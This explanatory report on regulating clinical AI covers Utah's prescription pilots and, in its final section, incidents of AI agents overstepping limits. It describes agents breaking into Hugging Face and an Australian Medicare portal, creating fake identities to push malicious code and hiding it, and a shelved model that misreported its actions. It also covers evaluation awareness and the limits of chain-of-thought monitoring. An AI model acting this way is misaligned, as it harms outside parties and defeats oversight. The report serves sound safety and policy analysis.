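Legislators in two states considered earlier versions in 2026 and passed neither. Tim Frost of Cicero Action presented Idaho's bill, H 945, to the House Business Committee on 27 March, two days after it was introduced. Members asked about human oversight, hacking and the technology experts on the proposed board, then voted to hold the bill in committee, according to the committee's *Minutes* (2026). Some opponents thought the bill regulated too much. Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, scored it at minus six for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, objecting to the new board, the fees and the barriers to entering the market.

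In Iowa, the Iowa Independent Physician Group made the opposite complaint and wanted a trained person to act as a safety check. Only a Cicero lobbyist spoke for the bill, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026), but House lawmakers advanced it on 24 March. BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) lists a House Appropriations Committee meeting on 1 April as the bill's last recorded step, and the session ended on 3 May. The text may soon appear in more states, because the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members include state legislators, has posted it as a draft model policy called the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

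### Better than which care?

Critics object that "better than today" doesn't specify a baseline. A company could compare its AI with the best doctors, average doctors or no care, and it has an incentive to choose the weakest comparison. Requiring AI to match the best doctors would be unreasonable, since very few patients see them. But if AI only had to be better than no care, a poor system could treat people who now have a good doctor.

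In principle, the AI should be compared with what each patient would otherwise get, but this is hard to administer. The Cicero bill has a category for people who cannot reach a clinician, yet it requires a licensed physician to refer them or attest to their need, which some of them will struggle to arrange.

A related worry is that introducing AI may make the existing care worse. If a county can offer its residents an AI, it has less reason to recruit a doctor, and the AI then looks better because the alternative is worse. This danger is real, but it doesn't defeat the argument. If half of the 800 patients in the example lost their doctors to the AI, 16 people in all would suffer serious harm, which is more than 12 but still far fewer than 28. Because losing doctors increases the harm, a regulator should track how many patients still have one, as well as how the AI performs.

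### Who does worse than the average

An average can also hide a group that the AI treats badly. An AI that harms 2% of its patients overall might harm 6.5% of those in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and 1.5% of the rest, perhaps because the group's records were rare in its training data. People in that group who had no care before would still gain, since their risk was 10%. Those who had a doctor would see their risk rise from 1% to 6.5%.

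Supporters answer that doctors also treat some groups worse than others, and that software is easier to test group by group. Both points are fair, but the second helps only if somebody runs the tests. Under the Cicero bill, benchmarks "may include" performance in subgroups, which leaves the choice to the regulator. A comparative standard could reasonably require results for every group the company means to serve, compared with the care that group gets now.

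### One fault in every copy

Doctors make different mistakes, so their overall error rate in a large population stays roughly steady from year to year, but every copy of a program can share the same fault. An AI with an average harm rate of 2% might harm 1% of its patients in nine years out of ten and 11% in the tenth, after a bad update. With a million patients, that is 110,000 people harmed in one year. An evaluator who saw only the good years would conclude that the AI was as safe as the doctors.

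The usual reply is that a company can also repair every copy at once, and that doctors share errors too, as when a guideline recommends a drug that later proves harmful. How reassuring this is depends on how quickly someone notices the fault and how many patients the system has by then. Limits on patient numbers would help, but the Cicero bill waives them for high-need patients and makes it easy for a company licensed in one state to get a licence in another. The bill gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of adequate insurance, but if one fault injured 1,000 people, the $3 million would come to $3,000 each.

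## The view that authority should be earned one task at a time

A regulator worried that every copy of a program may share the same fault can start by limiting the program to very few patients. Suppose a fault makes it write a dangerous prescription for 1 patient in 50. If 100,000 people used it from the first day, about 2,000 would receive a dangerous prescription. If it started with 250 people and a doctor read every prescription before it went out, she would see about five dangerous ones and could stop them.

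On the staged view, an AI clinician should gain permission for one narrow task on evidence that it can do that task, keep the permission by performing well, and lose it by failing. Hospitals give new doctors authority in much the same way. A supervisor checks a trainee's prescriptions at first, then lets her handle routine problems alone, then harder ones. A serious mistake can put her back under supervision.

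Nobody can know how a system will do with real patients until it has treated some, yet it seems reckless to let it treat them before anyone knows. The best argument for this approach is that it solves this problem. While a doctor approves every order, the system makes decisions about real patients, and a bad decision does little more than waste the doctor's time. Testing on old records is a poor substitute, because they don't include the patient who photographs the wrong pill bottle or forgets to mention a new drug.

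Staged permission also lets people act without first deciding whether AI is as good as a doctor. Someone who wants a professional in charge of cancer treatment can still accept software that renews a lisinopril prescription, and someone impatient to help people who have no doctor has a way to start. Regulators may also learn about their own rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that trying a new renewal process under supervision shows which of the usual steps protect patients and which only add delay.

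### Permission for a function

The AMA's framework of 13 October 2026 applies this idea to clinical AI in four parts: function, evidence and risk, authority and oversight, and accountability. For the lisinopril renewal, the function would be renewing one drug at an unchanged dose, a much narrower task than managing blood pressure. The strength of evidence required would depend on how much harm a bad renewal could do. Authority and oversight would cover whether the software sends the order itself and who checks it, and accountability would cover who answers to the patient.

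A footnote in the framework distinguishes authorising a function from granting a licence to practise. A licensed doctor may treat almost any illness and is trusted to recognise what she can't handle. When only a function is authorised, whoever wrote the limits makes that judgement. Abu Dhabi also issued an AI Clinician Framework in October, so interest in defining such a role extends beyond the United States.

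### Doctronic's renewals

Utah has the most developed trials of this approach. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy run a regulatory sandbox, in which a company is temporarily exempt from particular rules while it tries its product on real users under agreed conditions. In January 2026 the Office announced a pilot with Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The pilot was the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

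The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though its title calls it a draft. Doctronic's software may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including lisinopril, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

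A patient who wants a renewal opens an account, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. It then asks about things like side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether she has had any blood tests that were due. If her case fits the guidelines, the software approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes her to a doctor licensed in Utah. She or her pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

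Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy (level A2 on the autonomy scale). For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals itself and doctors review all of them afterwards (A3). After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

### One renewal written out

Liu and Liu's automation scope of practice would put such a permission into a standard form. The version below is for the 60-year-old woman whose lisinopril has run out. Most entries come from Doctronic's agreement, and the rest are illustrative, covering details the agreement omits or leaves vague.

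| Heading | Entry for lisinopril | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted act | Renew at the same dose for 30, 60 or 90 days | Agreement |
| Eligible patients | Utah residents with a confirmed identity and an existing prescription | Agreement |
| Information from the patient and pharmacy | Dispensing records, and her answers about symptoms, side effects, allergies and other medicines | Agreement |
| Blood tests | Potassium and kidney results from the past 12 months, which the system has seen | Illustrative |
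| Forbidden acts | New drugs, changed doses, controlled substances | Agreement |
| Handover to a doctor | Conflicting records, signs of complications, or a request from her or the pharmacist | Agreement |
| Loss of permission | Return to prior review after a serious injury or a change to the underlying model | Illustrative |

In the autonomy safety case, the company has to show why this permission is acceptable. Its main claim might be that the software can renew lisinopril for these patients, with doctors checking afterwards, without causing more harm than a careful doctor would. The company would also have to address each way a renewal could go wrong.

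The software might renew the wrong drug or dose, or renew a prescription for the wrong person. The identity check, the photograph and the pharmacy records guard against these errors, and the company could test them with deliberately mismatched prescriptions. Someone might also trick the software into exceeding its limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the release of controlled drugs. The monthly reports and sample checks are meant to catch a run of bad renewals that might otherwise go unnoticed.

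The case is weakest where the woman's health has changed and she doesn't know it. If her kidneys are failing, she may feel well and honestly report nothing new. The software would find no reason to refuse, and a doctor who reviewed only its notes would probably agree, but their agreement would be poor evidence about the main danger of lisinopril. The software also can't check whether the drug is working. Someone quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that, unlike a pharmacist, it can't measure the patient's blood pressure before a lisinopril renewal. A recent blood test and a blood pressure reading on file would supply most of the missing information, and Utah soon had to decide whether to require information of that kind.

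### The licensing board's protest

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, it argued that every refill needs a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The signatories had some reason to feel slighted, since Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, described the pilot as an opportunity for the medical board to learn.

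The next day, state officials refused the board's request for a suspension. In their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also told the board that such letters should come out of public meetings. The officials were probably right that suspension would have protected few patients in phase one. But the board's argument was about what happens when doctors stop approving each refill, and on that the officials mainly described the software's questions and promised that safety must come before promotion.

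On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) took up the missing information in a memorandum. Critics wanted Doctronic to see a patient's health record from her usual clinic, with its blood tests, blood pressure readings and notes. The Office considered three options:

- require the record, or a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician, before any renewal
- recommend one or the other and record why patients decline
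- leave the pilot as it was

The Office chose the middle option. Much of its reasoning compares that option with current practice, as CMS's "better than today" standard does. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill from their own records without a prescriber's approval. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could shut out the people most likely to benefit. The Office conceded that the comparison has limits, because a missing test result matters most in chronic disease.

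The drug list includes lisinopril, the diabetes drug metformin and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, which is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's main reassurance that the list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The Office itself names kidney and thyroid tests among the things a full record would add. Under the option it chose, a patient taking one of these drugs can decline both the record and the visit and still get her renewal.

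The Office was stricter about some other drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause them. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, it wanted standard questions about bleeding before each refill, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. It wanted to require a blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone and to bar the software from renewing short courses of steroids. It also wanted Doctronic to delete the claim in its terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

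These were proposals, and the state has acted on at least part of the advice about drugs. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state dropped two drugs after the protest, and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* now lists 190 drugs.

### The first five months

The state's figures for the pilot's first five months look good. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as complications or the need for new lab work. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

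At those rates, the software would recommend renewal for 180 of 250 requests. The reviewing doctors would accept about 164 of those recommendations and want more information, such as a laboratory result, before accepting the other 16. The software would refer the remaining 70 requests, about 22 of them needlessly. The Office had reason to call this overcaution "appropriate and welcome", because an unnecessary referral takes a little of somebody's time, while an unsafe renewal could put a patient in hospital.

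Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers worked for Doctronic and that the sample was small. The doctors may have been honest, but their employer needed high agreement to reach the next phase. They also judged each renewal on information the software had gathered, so they could not have noticed much of what it failed to ask about. Tellingly, when they did hesitate, they wanted more information.

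Doctronic had a second doctor review the renewals on which the first had asked for more. The second doctor agreed with the software in most of these cases, and counting them raises the agreement rate to 97%. But this procedure could only increase the rate. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the 164 renewals that the first accepted, but those weren't reviewed again. A fairer test would have two doctors separately review a random sample of all the cases without knowing the software's decisions.

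There was also little evidence before the launch, as Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, complained in JAMA Health Forum in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her commentary. At the time she also saw no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's results. The state has since published the five-month figures and begun an independent review. Mello also worried that AI renewals could remove a reason for doctors to see patients and check on other problems, which an expiring prescription provides. Doctronic's agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can refill without seeing a clinician.

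About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Office. Doctronic rated the cases in which its doctors and software disagreed as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The Office had no robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of benefit belong to the later phases. Because a doctor approved every renewal during this period, these results provide some evidence about the software's judgement in ordinary cases but almost none about what happens to patients when no doctor reviews the renewal first.

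### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system prescribe drugs that no doctor had chosen for the patient. Nolla Health's app, which costs about $5 a month, treats mild to moderate acne in adults. A patient scans her face and gives her medical history, and the software scores her acne, picks one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. A renewal starts from a diagnosis a doctor has already made, but here the software has to diagnose the patient as well as choose the treatment.

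The state has offset the harder judgement by allowing only milder drugs. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the agreement excludes oral medicines, severe acne, and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Nolla must report any adverse event within 24 hours and tell the state how often its software agrees with the reviewing doctors.

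The table compares Nolla's stages with those for Doctronic and Legion Health, which has an earlier Utah agreement to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants.

| Pilot | Doctors approve beforehand | Doctors review all afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals of common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion, renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
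| Nolla, first prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month |

Nolla was also the first company to meet the licensing board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This addresses the board's complaint about procedure in the Doctronic case. But the AMA's Whyte told the Los Angeles Times that AI systems practising on their own must meet the high standards set for humans, and that he did not think they could.

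The state announced two other pilots on the same day. August AI will renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Its initial list has about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones, and the state has added clearer liability terms, better links to health records and outside evaluation, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. These changes respond to several criticisms of the Doctronic pilot.

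Expect Fitness will offer physical therapy for pelvic-floor problems, including those that follow childbirth. The company's software assigns a diagnosis code from a questionnaire and drafts a home exercise plan, and licensed therapists review the plans in the initial phase, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three October pilots could eventually run without human review.

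### What earns promotion

A supervisor promotes a trainee after judging her ready, and the evidence behind that judgement matters. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure, such as the share of renewals the software approves and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of these measures. On the proposal's wording alone, the software could enter phase two after 250 patients, regardless of how it had performed. The state's reply to the board adds that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", but doesn't specify how much agreement would be enough.

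Legion's agreement is more exact. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of the lower threshold, and even the generous 97% would miss it. The comparison is rough, because the two companies handle different drugs and may count agreement differently, but it shows how much a written threshold matters.

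A program can agree with doctors almost every time and still miss the unsafe requests. Suppose doctors would approve 995 of every 1,000 renewal requests. A program that approved them all without reading them would agree with the doctors 99.5% of the time and pass both of Legion's tests, but it would miss all five patients who needed a doctor. A better rule would also count how many unsafe requests the software caught, and an evaluator could add invented ones if too few occurred naturally.

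A high bar can also reject a good system. If two careful doctors reviewing the same requests agree only 95% of the time, software as good as either of them will probably agree with a reviewer about 95% of the time and fail a higher bar. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy seems to have recognised this. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office expects companies to publish how often doctors disagree with the AI and with each other. Companies should also publish the date of each promotion and the results that triggered it, so that outsiders can tell whether promotions were based on evidence or on how much time had passed.

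The rules for demotion are looser. The Office can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, and it can demand a plan if the company breaks its obligations. But no rule in the agreement would return the software from phase two to phase one after, for example, a serious injury or a month of poor agreement. Cancelling the programme would embarrass the state and cut off patients who depend on it, so officials may hesitate to do so over a problem that would put a trainee under closer supervision the same day. Rules set in advance for automatic demotion would make the threat of losing authority more credible.

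### Whether one task predicts the next

When a hospital promotes a trainee, it assumes that someone who has handled simple cases carefully will handle harder ones carefully too. As with medical examinations, this assumption is less reliable for software, because its skill can vary a lot between tasks that look alike to a doctor.

Doctronic relied on this guess in its application. It offered a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a drug a patient has taken for years is no longer safe, so even an independent study of diagnosis would have provided little evidence that the software could notice unsafe drugs.

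The same problem arises inside the renewal pilot. If 250 patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, each drug would have about 1.3 patients. In practice, most requests will be for a few common drugs. Patients who renew several drugs will add some cases, but many drugs could still reach phase two without a doctor having checked a single renewal. The software would then be allowed to renew apixaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding, because of good results with lisinopril and statins. A strict staged approach would extend the software's authority one drug at a time, or at least one class at a time. August AI's plan to start with lower-risk drugs is a move in that direction.

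In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and that the company is exploring birth control, where the side effects include blood clots. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla eventually wants to build a system that handles a much wider range of medical decisions, and that the company claims more than 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests. Success with acne creams would be a reason to let Nolla try a harder task, but only under prior review.

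### The pressure to promote

Checking every order is expensive, and most of the saving comes from ending those checks. If a doctor's review cost $5 and a company handled 100,000 renewals a year, reviewing them all would cost $500,000, compared with $25,000 for reviewing 5%. Such a company will want to stop checking every order as soon as it can, and its customers may want the same if the savings reach them.

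Commercial pressure can also lead a company to change its software after the software has earned permission. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its referrals too cautious. His co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add drugs such as GLP-1s, the diabetes and weight-loss injections, once the system has proved safe. Tuning might well help patients who now wait unnecessarily. But doctors agreed 91% of the time with a version that referred more people, so someone would have to check the tuned system again. Mello uses the term "scope creep" for the general danger that, once an institution has accepted a tool, the vendor may make significant changes without the scrutiny that the original version received.

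Fierce Healthcare also describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients. The article may be mistaken. If the plan has changed, supervision became lighter before the software had left phase one, and the public deserves to know what evidence justified the change.

Doctronic claims on its page listing the 190 drugs that its AI can renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". Yet seven months into the pilot, Pavelle himself said that doctors were still in the loop. A patient who believes the page would expect a more independent system than the state had allowed by then.

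State officials have mixed incentives as well. They told the licensing board that Utah does not promote any private company, but the launch announcement had called the pilot a groundbreaking partnership and included Pavelle's hope that other states would follow. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Boyd, who runs the Office, wants pilots to have a viable way to expand. He has good reason to want this, as an Intermountain Health executive said at the same event that up to 40% of today's providers may have retired by 2035. Still, an office that has publicly championed a programme may find it harder to report that the programme failed.

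The evidence so far suggests that promotion is not automatic. Doctronic's software was still in phase one after seven months, the Office asked for tighter rules on several drugs, and officials said they were in no rush to reduce caution. Slow uptake could also explain the delay, since the company may not have had 250 patients. The harder test will come when a company with thousands of paying customers asks for more authority for a system that has passed every stage.

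The default when officials do nothing will then matter a great deal. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from the state before they reduce human oversight, so the doctors stay in place if the regulator is too busy or doubtful to approve the change. Under the Cicero Institute's model act, the company gets a provisional licence if the regulator misses the deadline.

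## The view that a good record is not enough without knowing how an agent will behave

Suppose an AI agent has paid 10,000 supplier invoices for a firm without a mistake, and its makers ask the firm to let it change suppliers' bank details. On the staged view, the record is a good reason to let it try under supervision. Many AI safety researchers would reply that the record is almost no evidence of how the agent will behave in the situation that worries them most, when it cannot finish its task without breaking a rule. If none of the invoices put the agent in that situation, nobody has seen how it responds.

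Suppose that before the agent starts work, the firm thinks there is a 90% chance that it will always keep to its limits and a 10% chance that it will do so only when that is easy. Either kind of agent would pay routine invoices without trouble, so 10,000 clean payments would leave those chances unchanged. They would change only if the firm saw the agent in a situation where the two kinds would act differently, such as when the bank refuses a payment and a colleague's password is in a shared folder.

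Each promotion also moves the agent away from the conditions under which it built its record. It handles more serious cases, gains new tools and has fewer people reading its work. The record predicts its later conduct only if none of those changes affects how it behaves.

In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a clean record is mainly evidence of ability. Integrity shows when keeping to one's principles means giving something up. A program may have no principles in the human sense, but it has dispositions, meaning tendencies to act in certain ways in situations that may not have come up yet. Greater ability makes a bad disposition more dangerous, because an agent that ignores a refusal usually needs skill to get past it.

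Nobody demands this of doctors. Hospitals can promote a trainee on her record, without examining her brain, because they know a lot about people in general. A doctor who is careful in clinic, for example, is very unlikely to break into the records office to finish her notes. The incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt that the same inference works for AI agents.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

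In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have, and it meant each agent to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents instead reached the internet, shared information on an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took some private data and also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents four days later.

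OpenAI invited three investigators from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

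The agents had instructions to use only one specified weakness in each target program. Their written reasoning shows that they had noticed this limit. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and continued with it. This later evidence makes it hard to accept an early suggestion in Fortune (2026) that the agents might not have considered their work cheating.

Of the 898 ExploitGym problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had found the right answer by cheating but assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check transcripts for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

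Agents running on the same model also behaved differently. Of 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, over 90% joined in, but a few refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Another agent stopped because the work was unauthorised, then resumed when a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. A record of that agent working alone would have been a poor guide to how it behaved with other agents.

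After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This should reassure ChatGPT's users, and it is the best evidence against using the incident to predict how products will behave. But it also supports the argument that a good record is not enough. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 tasks in the product and once in 100 elsewhere, a customer who had seen it complete 1,000 tasks in the product without misbehaving would probably have no hint of the higher rate.

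Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The agents caused an outage in early July, and the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board. So even a bad record may not protect anyone if the people who decide whether to continue have not seen it.

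### The Australian Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian government website is harder to dismiss than the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something and they hacked too much. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the sequence of events using documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

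The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to the conduct itself, saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". A clinic that used an agent to chase referrals or insurance approvals would need to know how the agent behaves when another organisation's computer refuses a request, because such refusals happen every day.

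OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August. It told the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the event, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". It later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The agency's staff then confirmed the weakness in the portal but had not noticed the intrusion themselves. Anyone judging OpenAI's agents on their public record would have missed this case for more than three months.

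### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with another company's model. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber-security exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

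In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

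AISI counted misbehavior in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, and in 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Those rates are unreliable because most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent, since later agents picked up accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and set the task up wrongly in some runs, which gave the agent reason to think it couldn't be solved legitimately. Yet agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

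AISI could not tell when the agent was treating its targets as real and when as part of a fictional exercise. If it thought they were fictional, its conduct is less alarming in one way, since people also do things in war games that they would never do in real life. But an agent that attacks real people because it thinks they are fictional would give a clinician or a firm little comfort.

AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, AISI planned an independent review with METR, which had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Such behaviour recurs, but nobody knows how many runs these incidents came from, so its rate is unknown.

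### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

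The same tests found that the model had become better at finishing hard tasks and gave up less often. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. This is the clearest case so far of a model's ability improving while its integrity declined. A customer who looked only at task completion would have preferred it to its predecessor.

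OpenAI based the decision on its own tests. Outsiders know about these tests mainly from interviews with the company, so they can't say how large the regression was. The decision is still fairly strong evidence, since a company has little reason to invent a fault that delays its product.

Tests of whether a model stays within its authorised scope can also disagree. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it has released, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within scope. AISI ran its own simulations and found the newer model more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings could be right, because a model might overstep less often across ordinary tasks but more often in one dangerous kind of task. A single score for staying in scope would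 hide that difference.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

If a record is not enough, the natural remedy is to test the agent in the situations the record leaves out. An evaluator can plant the colleague's password and watch whether the agent uses it. But some models now recognise such tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a model may behave better when it identifies a test in its reasoning. Human professionals also behave better when an inspector visits, but the inspector can check files the staff wrote before they knew she was coming.

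*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, September 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or withholding information from the user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But evaluation awareness also rose. In one comparison, a model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 2% of test runs before further training and 20.6% after.

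Schoen and colleagues also found causal evidence that models behaved covertly less often when they were aware of being tested and more often when they were not. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 7.9%. The measured rate falls by about a fifth, though the model's conduct outside tests hasn't changed. Recognising 20.6% of tests could not by itself explain a fall from 13% to 0.4%, so the training probably did some good. But a model might also recognise tests without mentioning it, and the 20.6% doesn't include those cases.

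### Reading an agent's stated reasoning

Much of what investigators know about these incidents comes from chain of thought, the text that models produce while working through a problem. OpenAI says that if its current monitoring of this text had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. On 20 September a monitoring system flagged an agent that was supposed to be offline but had reached a public chatbot. The alert came after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint.

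Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only when the reasoning that matters appears in the text. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions that included a hint at the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39%. Newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that scores better than its predecessor on alignment tests but is harder to monitor through its chain of thought.

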